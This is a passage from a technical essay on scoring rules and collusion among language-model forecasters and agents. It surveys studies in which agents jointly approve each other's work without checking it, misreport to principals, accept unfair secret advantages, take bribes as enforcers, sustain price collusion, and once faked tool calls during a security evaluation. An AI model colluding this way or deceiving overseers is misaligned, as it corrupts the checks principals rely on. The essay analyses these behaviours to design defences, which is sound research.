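| Variant | Pair's sure gain | Who pays for it | Sure gain if all three report 60% |
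|---|---|---|---|
| WALLA I | 0.125w | The honest 50% forecaster | 0 |
| WALLA II | 0.1875w | The principal | 0.21w |

The variant that protects against one-player arbitrage therefore gives the pair half as much again. It does at least spare the honest outsider.

The members would need side payments, as they would under separate scores.

### When the pair also chooses its wagers

Even models that agree can earn more by coordinating their wagers and having one of them misreport. Suppose two models both believe the chance of rain is 90%, an outsider reports 50% and wagers 0.25, and c is 1/2. Under WALLA I, if both models report honestly and choose their wagers separately, each wagers 0.18, and together they expect to earn 0.034. Instead, one could wager 0.10 on a 0% chance of rain. It would expect to lose 0.16, but its bad forecast would lower its partner's baseline. The partner could then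 wager 0.69 on an honest forecast and expect to earn 0.24. Together they would expect to earn 0.081, more than twice what they would earn by both reporting honestly and wagering separately.

A decoy can produce a risk-free profit when the outsider wagers very little. Suppose the outsider reports 50% and wagers 0.01. One member of the pair wagers 0.01 on a 0% chance of rain, and the other wagers 0.10 on a 28% chance. After tax, the pair earns 0.006 whether or not it rains. The decoy creates the disagreement that one-player arbitrage requires, so the pair needn't wait for honest models to disagree.

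WALLA II is more robust here. Working through its payments shows that a pair facing one outsider can't guarantee itself a profit with any combination of reports and wagers. In the example with two 90% models, the decoy would reduce their expected earnings from 0.018 to about 0.01. But they could raise their expected earnings to 0.051 if one of them wagered nothing, because each model's honest forecast raises the other's baseline.

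In a larger pool, the tax instead gives an operator a reason to enter the same model twice, because the total tax on two half-size wagers is half the tax on one full-size wager. Suppose a model has an expected advantage of 0.41 over ten others with wagers of 0.25 each. Under WALLA I, an operator with one account would wager 0.41 and expect to earn 0.084. With two accounts, the operator would wager 0.32 from each and expect to earn 0.130 in total. The model's combined weight in the forecast would also rise from 0.41 to 0.64, although the second account adds no information.

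The limit on the principal's loss also applies to coalitions, but a coalition can come close to it. Suppose two models are certain of the answer and nobody else makes a significant wager. One wagers a tiny amount on the wrong answer, and the other wagers 2 on the right one. The second model beats its baseline by nearly 2 and pays 2 in tax, for a profit of almost 2. The limit applies to each question separately, so the pair could repeat this whenever it is sure of the answer.

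Neyman and Roughgarden's larger penalty would not fit easily into WALLA. For three models with equal fixed wagers, the principal could remove the pair's sure gain by subtracting four times WALLA II's baseline, but then a model's best wager would no longer measure its advantage. If all three models believe the chance of rain is 60%, each expects a score of 0.52 but would have to beat a baseline of 2.08, and the highest possible score is 1. All three would wager nothing, so the principal would have no weights for combining their forecasts.

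## 2026: experiments with language-model agents rewarded together

The WALLA experiments could not show whether models learn to collude, but other recent experiments come closer. Researchers gave groups of language-model agents a shared task or reward, then observed whether the agents began to misreport together and whether they kept doing it.

Few of these experiments test arbitrage in the strict sense, because the agents' joint misreport usually reduces their reward under some outcome. Nobody appears to have rewarded several language models by a strictly proper scoring rule, let them transfer the reward among themselves, and checked whether they took the guaranteed gain.

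*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures a sure profit, but for a single model. The paper describes asking 14 related questions about stocks to the open model GPT-OSS-120B, on 100 combinations of a stock and a date. The model's probabilities were slightly inconsistent, so someone betting against them could guarantee an average profit of 0.2% of the money staked. A coalition's profit comes instead from disagreement among its members.

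### Two agents that approve each other's work

In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026), pairs of agents check each other's work over ten episodes. In each episode, both agents solve their own task, such as looking for a bug in code. They then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. An agent may accept only after receiving the other's complete log of tool calls. But a log is typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, and an agent can send only about 1,000, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject.

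Each agent receives 10 points if its verdict on the other's work is right, and another 10 if the other's verdict on its work is right, so the two always receive the same amount. Rejecting the other's work usually earns less than accepting it. After each episode, the agents see their reward and learn which verdicts were wrong, and each writes a private note that stays in its memory.

The two agents came to accept each other's work without the log in 93.6% of the runs, across ten models. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) rescored some of these runs and found large differences between models. Gemma 4 31B colluded in 14% of episodes and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 85%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks, 91.5%, and colluded in 82% of episodes, so greater ability at the task did not prevent collusion.

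Collusion starts in one of two ways. Sometimes the agents agree on it openly in their messages. In a later run of the game, a Gemini agent pointed out that full logs would not fit and proposed accepting work whenever the conclusions seemed reasonable. Other times, one agent privately decides that the rule need not apply as written. Of 100 agents running on Qwen3.6, 98 wrote a note saying so before first accepting work without the log. Agents that had been rejecting work switched to accepting it 64% of the time after such a note, and 11% of the time after any other note.

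### Why no side payment is needed

The Qwen model that Luo, Fu and colleagues studied gets 87% of its tasks right. If both agents are that reliable, each earns the following reward per episode on average.

| | The other accepts | The other rejects |
|---|---|---|
| It accepts | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| It rejects | 10.0 | 2.6 |

Accepting adds 7.4 points whatever the other agent does, so each agent does best by accepting, even without a side payment or promise. Because the reward is pooled, each agent also gains 7.4 points if it persuades the other to accept, so both have a reason to propose an open agreement.

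Accepting work without checking it is not arbitrage, because accepting work that turns out to be wrong carries a 10-point penalty. An agent that accepts work it thinks is probably correct is reporting its real belief, and misleads the principal only about having checked. The principal wants checked verdicts but rewards accurate ones, and an unchecked guess is accurate 87% of the time.

### After collusion has formed

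In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested what it takes to stop such a pair. He used a shorter version of the game, with only code tasks, and let pairs play until they had accepted each other's work twice. He then saved their memories and restarted each pair several times from that point, changing one thing each time. He tested 15 pairs from each of three models. The table shows the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the log.

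| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| 10-point penalty, no explanation | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| 10-point penalty, with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
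| Past messages deleted, reward stops | 0 | 100 | 45 |
| Reasons for verdicts deleted, reward stops | 26 | 99 | 100 |
| Private notes deleted, reward stops | 66 | 100 | 90 |
| All memory wiped, reward stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never rewarded | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pairs that never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was necessary to start the behaviour. Once it had started, two of the three models carried on almost as before, even when every episode opened with a notice that rewards had ended.

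The penalty deducted 10 points for each acceptance without the log. An agent can never gain more than 10 points by accepting instead of rejecting, so the penalty should have removed the individual incentive to accept, but it may have left a joint one. Suppose the penalty falls only on the agent that accepts, and both agents are right 87% of the time. Each then expects 7.4 points if both accept and 2.6 if both reject, so the pair still does better by accepting. But an agent that rejects while its partner accepts expects 10 points, so each now has a reason to reject. The three forecasters who share a pooled reward and agree to say 60% are in the same position.

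The agents may not have worked this out. They had only four episodes to notice an unexplained penalty, and may have just repeated their earlier behavior. A message naming the violation had a large effect on GPT-6-Luna but a small effect on the other two models.

After the reward had ended, replacing one agent with a newcomer of the same model with a blank memory stopped joint acceptance, but only because the newcomer always rejected. The remaining agent still accepted unchecked work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. Cahyono told some of the GPT-6-Luna agents that they had a new partner, and their acceptance rate stayed at 73%.

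While the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept too. Pairs with one experienced agent returned to collusion within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 for pairs of newcomers. DeepSeek pairs always colluded within five episodes, with or without an experienced agent. When the newcomer was from a different model, collusion still returned in 69 of 90 runs.

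Each agent seems to have learned that a summary is good enough evidence, and it keeps that lesson in its memory rather than in an understanding with a particular partner. Collusion that began with an open agreement was as durable as collusion that began privately, although only 9 of the 45 pairs had made an open agreement.

Making the rule possible to follow was the most reliable remedy that left the agents' memories intact. Cahyono announced that complete logs would now fit, and planted faulty work for one agent to check. Experienced colluders read the logs, and they accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

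Cahyono notes that the persistence figures may be too high for pairs in general, because he used only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes. He also tried two market games but abandoned them because even new agents did not compete, so he could not have told lasting collusion from ordinary behaviour. The agents learned only from text in their memory and were not trained on the reward. Wiping the memory was therefore enough to end the collusion, but a model that had learned to collude in training would still do so after a wipe.

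### Paying for evidence instead of accuracy

One way to fix the game is to keep paying for accurate verdicts and to add a penalty for accepting bad work. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1, and accepting bad work costs a further λ. If the other agent is right with probability p, blind acceptance still pays unless λ is more than

(4p − 2)/(1 − p).

The penalty has to exceed 11 at 87%, 36 at 95%, and 196 at 99%. The principal would need to raise it every time the agents improved, and would have to know how good they were.

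PROVE, the training method that Luo, Fu and colleagues propose, makes the reward depend on the evidence.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work correct | 1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work wrong | −1 | 1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Accepting without the log now takes a point off the agents' total, however reliable the other agent is, so two agents cannot gain by approving each other blindly. They also cannot vouch for each other, because a simple program decides whether the log arrived by comparing the messages with the original. Unlike debate training, which gives a second model a reason to object to bad work, PROVE gives the reviewer itself a reason to wait for evidence.

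The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 six-episode games. The agents still saw the old points and feedback during these games, and only the training used the new reward. The researchers then tested the model on ten-episode games with new tasks.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both accept without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Single verdicts that accept without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
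| Own tasks solved | 87.0% | 86.5% |

The difference in tasks solved is well within the margin of error, which runs from a loss of 5.2 percentage points to a gain of 4.0, so the result rules out a large drop but not a small one. Avoiding a large drop required a separate reward for each agent that got its own task right. After a third of the training, a version without this reward solved 80.8% of its tasks, compared with 86.7% for the version with it, and colluded more.

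The trained agents resisted more pressure than the untrained ones. Because they rejected work more often, they were told 164 times that they had wrongly rejected good work, compared with 50 times for the untrained agents. They wrote notes about relaxing the rule after 32% of these messages, compared with 78% for the untrained agents, and followed such a note by accepting work only 9% of the time, compared with 72%. A trained agent paired with an untrained one accepted work without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts, so its restraint did not depend on its partner having the same training.

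When the log could be sent and arrived complete, the model accepted 92% of the time, as before, so it had not simply learned to reject everything. In those same games, it still accepted work without an exact copy of the log in a third of its verdicts, down from 47.5%. Nearly two thirds of these acceptances followed a log that was almost complete or differed only in format.

PROVE suits tasks in which a program can check the evidence. Its training also used the correct answers, which a principal who relies on agents to review each other often won't have. PROVE also requires evidence that the agents cannot forge. Luo, Fu and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026, when agents in an internal OpenAI security evaluation worked together to break into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had faked tool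 calls in their transcripts.

### Agents that can pay each other

The peer-verification game leaves out side payments, which most of the coalitions in the theory depend on. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can use them. Six models played games in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each player gains more by defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other earns nothing.

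A contract can change this by making a lone defector pay the other player 2. The defector then ends up with 1 instead of 3, so cooperating is best whatever the other player does. In the experiment, the models proposed such contracts and voted on them, and the software enforced the winning contract if the players accepted it. On average over four games, the models achieved 80% of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 7% when they had no contract or other aid. They achieved 70% when they could hand their decisions to a mediator whose plan they knew in advance, much as forecasters could leave their reports to an intermediary.

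Models can therefore write and honour the kind of contract a coalition of forecasters needs, at least if someone else enforces it. The forecasters' problem is somewhat harder because everyone in these games can see who defected, whereas Neyman's formula for side payments depends on what each member would have reported honestly, which the others cannot observe.

Payments can also corrupt an agent that is supposed to enforce the rules. Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, ran 4,320 games with five players. Each player received 10 points per round and could contribute some of them to a common pool, which helped the group but reduced the contributor's own points. One player, the leader, could fine the others, and in some games the others could offer the leader payments.

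A fine in this game benefits nobody because the points disappear. A leader that takes 1 point to waive a 5-point fine therefore leaves itself and the member better off, but the rest of the group loses the contribution that the fine was meant to encourage. As leader, GPT-5.6 Luna fined members who contributed nothing an average of 7.7 points if they made no offer and 1.8 if they did. Instructions to put the group's earnings first lowered these averages to 2.3 and 0.7 but did not remove the gap. No contract bound the leader, so it could have taken the payment and imposed the fine anyway.

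Members chose whether to make an offer, so other differences between the rounds might explain part of the gap. But allowing payments lowered the group's earnings by between 5.5% and 8.4%, depending on the leader's instructions. Payments still lowered earnings, by between 8.4% and 20.2%, when everyone's contributions, offers and fines were public.

With Claude Haiku 5.5, by contrast, members rarely offered payments, and leaders did not reward those who did. Whether a group of agents discovers side payments may therefore depend a good deal on the model.

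### An offer to join

A coalition also needs willing members. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered twelve models a secret advantage to share with one other player in a competitive game. They told the models that the advantage was unfair to everyone else, and ten of the twelve still accepted at least 98% of the time.

The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every such offer. When the researchers described the same advantage neutrally, these models accepted between 49% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of advantage. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also answered differently when the wording changed. A warning about ethics cut acceptance to 16% or less among the larger models, though three of the four smallest still accepted more than half the time.

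This matters for the web portal that Chun and Shachter imagined, which collects forecasts and submits one common number. The portal could truthfully be described as a convenience, so a model that refuses to collude might still sign up.

In a card game that rewards bluffing, partners who accepted the advantage of a private channel used about 74% of their messages to promise not to challenge each other, and their average score rose from 10 to 32 points per game. They gained at the other players' expense, like a coalition under relative scores, but needed no transfers because both partners' own scores rose. This stage tested only four small, older models, so the size of the gain may be a poor guide to the gain for current models.

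### Threats in place of contracts

Sellers who keep prices high together usually cannot sign a contract to do so. Each avoids undercutting the others because the others would respond with low prices later. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how well this deterrent works among language-model agents that set prices repeatedly, using versions of DeepSeek-R1.

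| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one a smaller model | 21% |
| One patient agent and one that wants quick profits | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One agent and one simpler learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

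The threat of low prices works only if both sides care about the future and can see what the other did, so differences in patience and data weaken it. More sellers also make it harder to keep prices up, although three agents raised them further than two did. A difference in model size had little effect because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

The same kind of threat could hold forecasters to an agreement if they share a pooled reward. When the 40%, 50% and 90% forecasters all say 60%, each share rises by 0.093. The 90% forecaster could expect another 0.06 by reporting 90% while the others still say 60%. But if the others then reported honestly, it would lose 0.093 on every later question like this one. So it does better by keeping the agreement if the chance of another such question is always above 39%. The other two gain less by breaking the agreement, so they would keep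 it even if that chance were lower.

A principal may not be able to prevent this by hiring a mixture of models. The pricing results suggest it might help, but Cahyono's mixed pairs went back to colluding most of the time. In his game, each agent gains by accepting, whatever its partner does, so the two models don't need to understand or trust each other. A mixture is more likely to help where colluders depend on each other's restraint.

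### Rewards for reporting collusion

A principal can also reward one colluder for reporting the others, as competition authorities already do with firms. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the example of the truck maker MAN, which avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European price cartel.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, designed a similar scheme for AI agents that share out tasks. Every agent pays a deposit when it joins. The first to report a planned collusion, with evidence that proves correct, receives the deposits of the others involved. If five agents plan to collude and each has paid 1,000, the first to report gains 4,000. A reporter must also put down a second deposit, which it loses if the accusation is false. Reports that come after the damage earn nothing.

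The colluders can respond with a side contract in which each member, before they start, hands over collateral that it will lose if it reports the group. Once the collateral is worth more than 4,000, a member would lose more by reporting than it would gain. The principal could raise the deposits, but the colluders could then raise the collateral, and the principal may not know how much they have set aside.

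Liu and colleagues therefore make reports anonymous. The reporter signs with a cryptographic method that proves it is one of the agents without revealing which one, and collects the reward at an address that nobody can trace to it. If the colluders cannot tell who reported them, they cannot take that member's collateral.

This protection has gaps. If only the two colluding agents know about their collusion, each can tell if the other reports it. A larger group could agree to destroy everyone's collateral whenever its members lose their deposits, so the reporter would lose its collateral even if nobody identified it.

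Colluders who can make binding side payments could also neutralise the reward by agreeing in advance that anyone who collects it must return it. The scheme pays the reporter out of the other members' deposits, so a report moves money within the coalition without reducing its total. An enforceable agreement would remove the distrust between colluders that the scheme relies on.

In simulations with ten agents, all the colluders went ahead with colluding when there was no deposit. With the models' randomness turned off, a deposit of 1,000 points stopped Gemini 3.1 Pro completely, while stopping DeepSeek V3.2 took 2,000. Each part of the scheme seemed to matter. At a deposit of 1,000, removing anonymity raised DeepSeek's collusion rate from 63% to 85%. At a deposit of 500, removing the reward raised ChatGPT-5.4's rate from 53% to 67%.

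Those deposits are far smaller than the proof requires. The proof covers the case where two colluders take over all the work, so each deposit has to equal half the total profit from all tasks in the system. With 1,000 tasks paying 100 points each, as in the simulations, that could be as much as 50,000 points.

Idowu and colleagues point out that punishing AI agents is also difficult because an operator can copy, modify or restart them at almost no cost. A deposit helps a little, since the operator has to pay it again for each new agent. But if one operator owns all the colluding agents, a report would only move the operator's own money between accounts, so none of the agents would have a reason to report.

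## Which assumptions of the arbitrage-free rules hold for trained models

The theory of arbitrage assumes that participants keep what they earn, can pay each other, and hold different beliefs. Trained models only partly fit this description. A model that earns money for its operator comes close, unlike one whose only reward is a number used in training.

### What one model can give another

In reinforcement learning, the training program calculates a reward after the model finishes its response, then uses it to adjust the model's weights. The model never holds the reward, so it can't transfer any of it to another model. If the three rain forecasters were models in training, the 40% model could promise to give up 0.31 of its reward if it rains, but it couldn't move that amount into another model's update without tampering with the training program.

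A model can still raise another model's reward by forecasting badly if the rule subtracts the first model's score from the second's reward. Suppose two models each receive their own score minus the other's, and both believe the chance of rain is 50%. If one reports 0% while the other reports 50%, the first expects to lose 0.50 and the second expects to gain 0.50. They could take turns doing this. They couldn't if each model's reward depended only on its own score, because a bad forecast would then hurt only the model that made it.

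Ordinary training gives little support to this kind of bargain. It credits each report only with the reward for that question, so a favour counts as a loss even if it is returned later. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) may have seen a similar effect within a single model. They trained a model to forecast the same events on several dates, and let one version keep a notebook between dates. That version did slightly worse than the one without. They suspect this is because the training rewarded each date's forecast separately, so a note that helped later forecasts earned no reward.

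Deployed agents that keep score in points can trade them if the surrounding software allows it. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents played a board game in which one player often needed chips that the other held. Under one type of contract, a player could promise that if it reached the goal, it would give its partner up to 20 of its own points. A third model wrote down the terms, both players had to accept them, and a program moved the points at the end.

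Agents without a contract can exchange favours over repeated tasks, but this works less well than an enforced contract. In the games of Tewolde and colleagues, agents that played repeatedly with the same partner achieved 59% of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 80% under enforced contracts. When partners changed every round and agents could only look up each other's records, the figure fell to 23–32%. Wyse and colleagues add that operators can start and end AI agents at will, so an agent may lack the stable reputation that long-term favours require.

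Agents that control money can make the transfers the theory assumes. The open standard x402 lets agents pay for online services in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. According to *A402* (2026), it processed more than 100 million payments in its first seven months, worth $24 million in total, or about 24 cents each. A principal would have trouble spotting a side payment among them, although these figures are not evidence of collusion. According to *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026), an x402 payment looks like any other transfer of its type on the public ledger, and an intermediary submits it instead of the paying agent.

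An operator that owns several of the models needs no transfers, because it can choose all their reports and collect all their rewards.

### How much models disagree

Under separate scores, a coalition's sure gain depends on how far apart its members' forecasts are. Copies of one model with the same context give different forecasts only because their answers are sampled at random. If those forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, each copy gains 0.02 when all of them report the average, compared with 0.093 per forecaster in the rain example. The principal loses little, because the average is a better guide to the model's belief than any single sample.

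*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) supports treating this variation as noise. It tested 15 models on rough numerical estimates. For a given question and run, the errors of two samples from the same model were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03.

Copies can still use expected arbitrage, because under Neyman and Roughgarden's rule even forecasters who agree can expect to gain by lying together.

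Different models have more to gain, but they also make many of the same mistakes:

- In the study of numerical estimates, the average errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with measures less sensitive to extreme values.
- Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions. These are old models. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.
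- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared which questions 15 newer models got wrong. The average correlation was 0.46 on a mix of subjects and 0.38 on a harder test, and slightly higher for models from the same provider.
- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

Models can have highly correlated errors even when their forecasts are far apart, because each error is the gap between the forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. For example, suppose two forecasters independently pick random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If half the events happen, their errors have a correlation of 0.86. Spiro's figure is therefore weak evidence of how much those models could gain from arbitrage.

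The spread of the forecasts is a better measure. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use a standard identity:

squared error of the average forecast = average squared error of the members − average squared distance from the average forecast.

The last term is how much an ensemble gains from diversity. Twice this term is the guaranteed gain per member when a coalition reports its average. So a principal who chooses models because they disagree usefully also chooses a group that can gain more from collusion.

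Aitchison and colleagues tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 questions. The best team used two forecasts from a model trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Replacing Grok 4 lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where a perfect forecast scores 100, while replacing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other models.

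Luo and colleagues, who designed the WALLA wagering rules, distinguish two reasons for disagreement. Copies of a model that start from the same beliefs may see different evidence, while different models may judge the same evidence differently. The copies should change their forecasts when they hear each other's, and may end up agreeing. Different models are more likely to keep disagreeing after discussion. In both cases, an intermediary that collects the forecasts before any discussion can still make a sure profit.

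### Why the correction drops out of training

Neyman and Roughgarden's rule gives each forecaster its own score plus a correction that depends only on the other forecasters' reports and the outcome. In the most common kind of training, this correction does not affect what a model learns on average.

Let π(r) be the probability that a model gives report r in a particular context. Policy-gradient training, which Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, describe for language models, adjusts the weights on average by

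the average of reward × ∇log π(r),

where ∇log π(r) is the direction in which to change the weights to make report r more likely. Now suppose the reward is the model's own score plus a correction B. If B does not vary with r, it contributes

B × Σ π(r) ∇log π(r) = B × Σ ∇π(r) = B × ∇1 = 0.

The first step uses the identity π(r) ∇log π(r) = ∇π(r). The sum is then zero because the probabilities of all possible reports add up to 1 whatever the weights are.

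For example, suppose a model reports 60% with probability 0.7 and 40% with probability 0.3, and a single weight controls the balance between the two reports. In the usual setup, each unit of reward moves the weight up by 0.3 after a report of 60% and down by 0.7 after a report of 40%. Adding the same correction B to the reward after either report therefore moves the weight by an average of 0.7 × 0.3B − 0.3 × 0.7B = 0.

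Neyman and Roughgarden's rule trains the same behaviour on average as the plain quadratic score, provided that the models draw their reports independently, given what each has seen, and the training program credits each report only with its own reward. This also holds for copies that share the same weights. Under these conditions, the plain score is also safer than coalition theory suggests, because the model whose estimate is 40% gets no credit for what its partners gain when it reports 60%.

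The correction can still add noise. With 100 models, it includes a penalty of 9,801 times the score of the others' average, which could easily outweigh the model's own score. A developer can avoid this by drawing several reports from one model, comparing them with the same set of other reports, and subtracting their average reward from each one's reward. The correction is then the same for every draw and cancels exactly.

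### When models learn from the total

Suppose the training program instead credits every model with the group's total reward. If the models are scored separately and report independently, this makes no difference on average, because the other models' scores only add a term that does not vary with r. In a two-player debate with rewards of r and 1 − r, the total is always 1, so the models would learn nothing.

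Under Neyman and Roughgarden's rule, learning from the total reward makes the models dishonest, because each model's report affects the others' rewards. If three models submit the same report, each receives its own score minus four times that score, which is minus three times the score apart from the small α term. The group therefore does best by forecasting as badly as possible.

Suppose all three models believe the chance of rain is 60% and α is −1. Each expects −2.08 if they all report honestly and 0.20 if they all report 0%. The worst common report is about 62%, close to the honest 60%, so training on the total would push the models away from honest reports and towards 0% or 100%.

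The same thing can happen when a developer compares whole versions of a model by running three copies of each. If the chance of rain is 50%, copies of an honest version average −2 each, while copies of a version that always claims to be certain of rain average −0.5, so the developer would keep the dishonest version. Under the plain score, the honest copies would average 0.5 and the dishonest copies 0.

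Messages between models also break the independence condition. A message can change the other models' reports, so the correction no longer cancels when the training program credits the message. Training could then reinforce misleading messages under any rule that rewards a model for its rivals' mistakes. In the PROVE experiments on peer verification, Luo, Fu and colleagues credited each verdict with its own reward and each message with the average reward of both agents' verdicts. That average would not reward a message for helping its sender at the other agent's expense.

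Plain scores give models no reason to mislead each other, but models that share their evidence before reporting earn the most when they all report the best combined forecast. The principal then gets an accurate number but can't see where the models differed.

### Dividing rewards by their spread

Many developers train models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which draws a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the results by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Ye and colleagues proved that subtracting the average is harmless under a strictly proper score. With a group of eight, the subtraction shrinks the average update by an eighth but doesn't change its direction.

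Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores can remove the incentive to be honest. The standard deviation depends on the outcome, so the division gives some outcomes more weight than others. Ye and colleagues showed that, for large groups, the model learns as if each outcome's probability had been divided by the standard deviation of the scores under that outcome, then rescaled so the probabilities add up to 100%.

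Suppose the chance of rain is 60% and the model's reports cluster closely around 60%. Under the quadratic score, a small change in the report changes the score 1.5 times as much on a dry day as on a wet one, so the scores are 1.5 times as spread out on dry days. Dividing by this spread therefore gives dry days too little weight. The true odds of rain are 1.5 to 1, but the model learns as if they were 2.25 to 1, or 69%. Once its reports reach 69%, the target moves to 77%, and it keeps rising towards 100%.

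Bereket and Leskovec saw this happen with the logarithmic score. In a simulation, models trained with GRPO reported the highest available probability for events above 50% and the lowest for events below it. They also trained the language model Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene experiments. Its average calibration error was 0.29 with the division and at most 0.04 with three methods that left it out.

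Ye and colleagues found the same problem in a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, under both the quadratic and the logarithmic score. In both studies, the division hardly affected how often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the problem.

### Outcomes, copies and risk

A scoring rule rewards honesty only if the outcome is known and does not depend on the reports. When a panel of models decides what counts as true, the best report is the probability that the panel will say yes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine language-model judges were worth only about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, far more often than independent judges would be.

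Models that can influence the panel can choose the outcome that earns them the most. If each model were scored separately, they would all claim to be certain and persuade the panel to agree. Under Neyman and Roughgarden's rule with α at −1, three models that all claimed certainty would earn 3 each if the panel contradicted them, but −4 each if it agreed.

In peer grading, the agents set each other's outcomes directly, and most of the pairs described earlier learned to approve work without checking it. PROVE avoids this by rewarding verdicts based on evidence that a program can check.

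The rule also assumes a fixed number of participants, but Idowu and colleagues note that operators can copy agents at almost no cost. Suppose the principal adds a constant to each payment so that no forecaster can owe money. With three forecasters, the one that reports 90% receives 4.95 if it rains and 2.45 if it stays dry. If its operator adds a second account that also reports 90%, the principal must raise both the penalty and the constant, and the two accounts together receive 10.52 or 14.92. The operator more than doubles its pay without giving the principal any new information.

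Keeping the old penalty factor of 4 instead of 9 would not solve the problem. With four participants, the 40% forecaster and one of the 90% forecasters could gain 0.14 under either outcome by both reporting 65%.

Strict properness assumes that participants are risk-neutral, caring only about their average reward. Luo and colleagues make this assumption for language models, and it fits policy-gradient training reasonably well because the average update depends on the average reward. But Neyman and Roughgarden's rule deters only coalitions that refuse to risk a loss. Training models on a shared total does not make them avoid that risk, so the greater danger is expected arbitrage, in which a coalition gains on average but can lose in some outcomes.

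Large payments matter less in training, where a reward costs the developer nothing, but they are a problem when the principal has to pay outside operators real money.

The table shows what each setting guarantees. Its forecasting rows assume that the outcome is known and independent of the reports, and that training does not divide rewards by their spread.

| Setting | One model acting alone | A coalition | In training |
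|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | Honesty pays best | Sure gain if members disagree | Favours honesty if models report independently |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's rule | Honesty pays best | No sure gain, but expected gains remain | Same as separate scores with individual credit, but favours false reports if models learn from the total |
| Debate between two models | Winning pays best, honestly or not | Cannot change the total reward | Needs individual credit, and a judge with no stake in the verdict |
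| Wagering ensemble | Honest forecasts pay best at any positive wager | Sure gains remain, but the principal's loss is limited | Experiments trained only the wagers |
| Pooled team reward, from separate scores | Honesty pays best, but the incentive is weaker | Sure gain if members disagree, without side payments | Favours honesty if models report independently |
| Peer grading | Approving unchecked work pays if peers are usually right | Can gain by approving each other's work | Needs rewards based on evidence that agents cannot forge |
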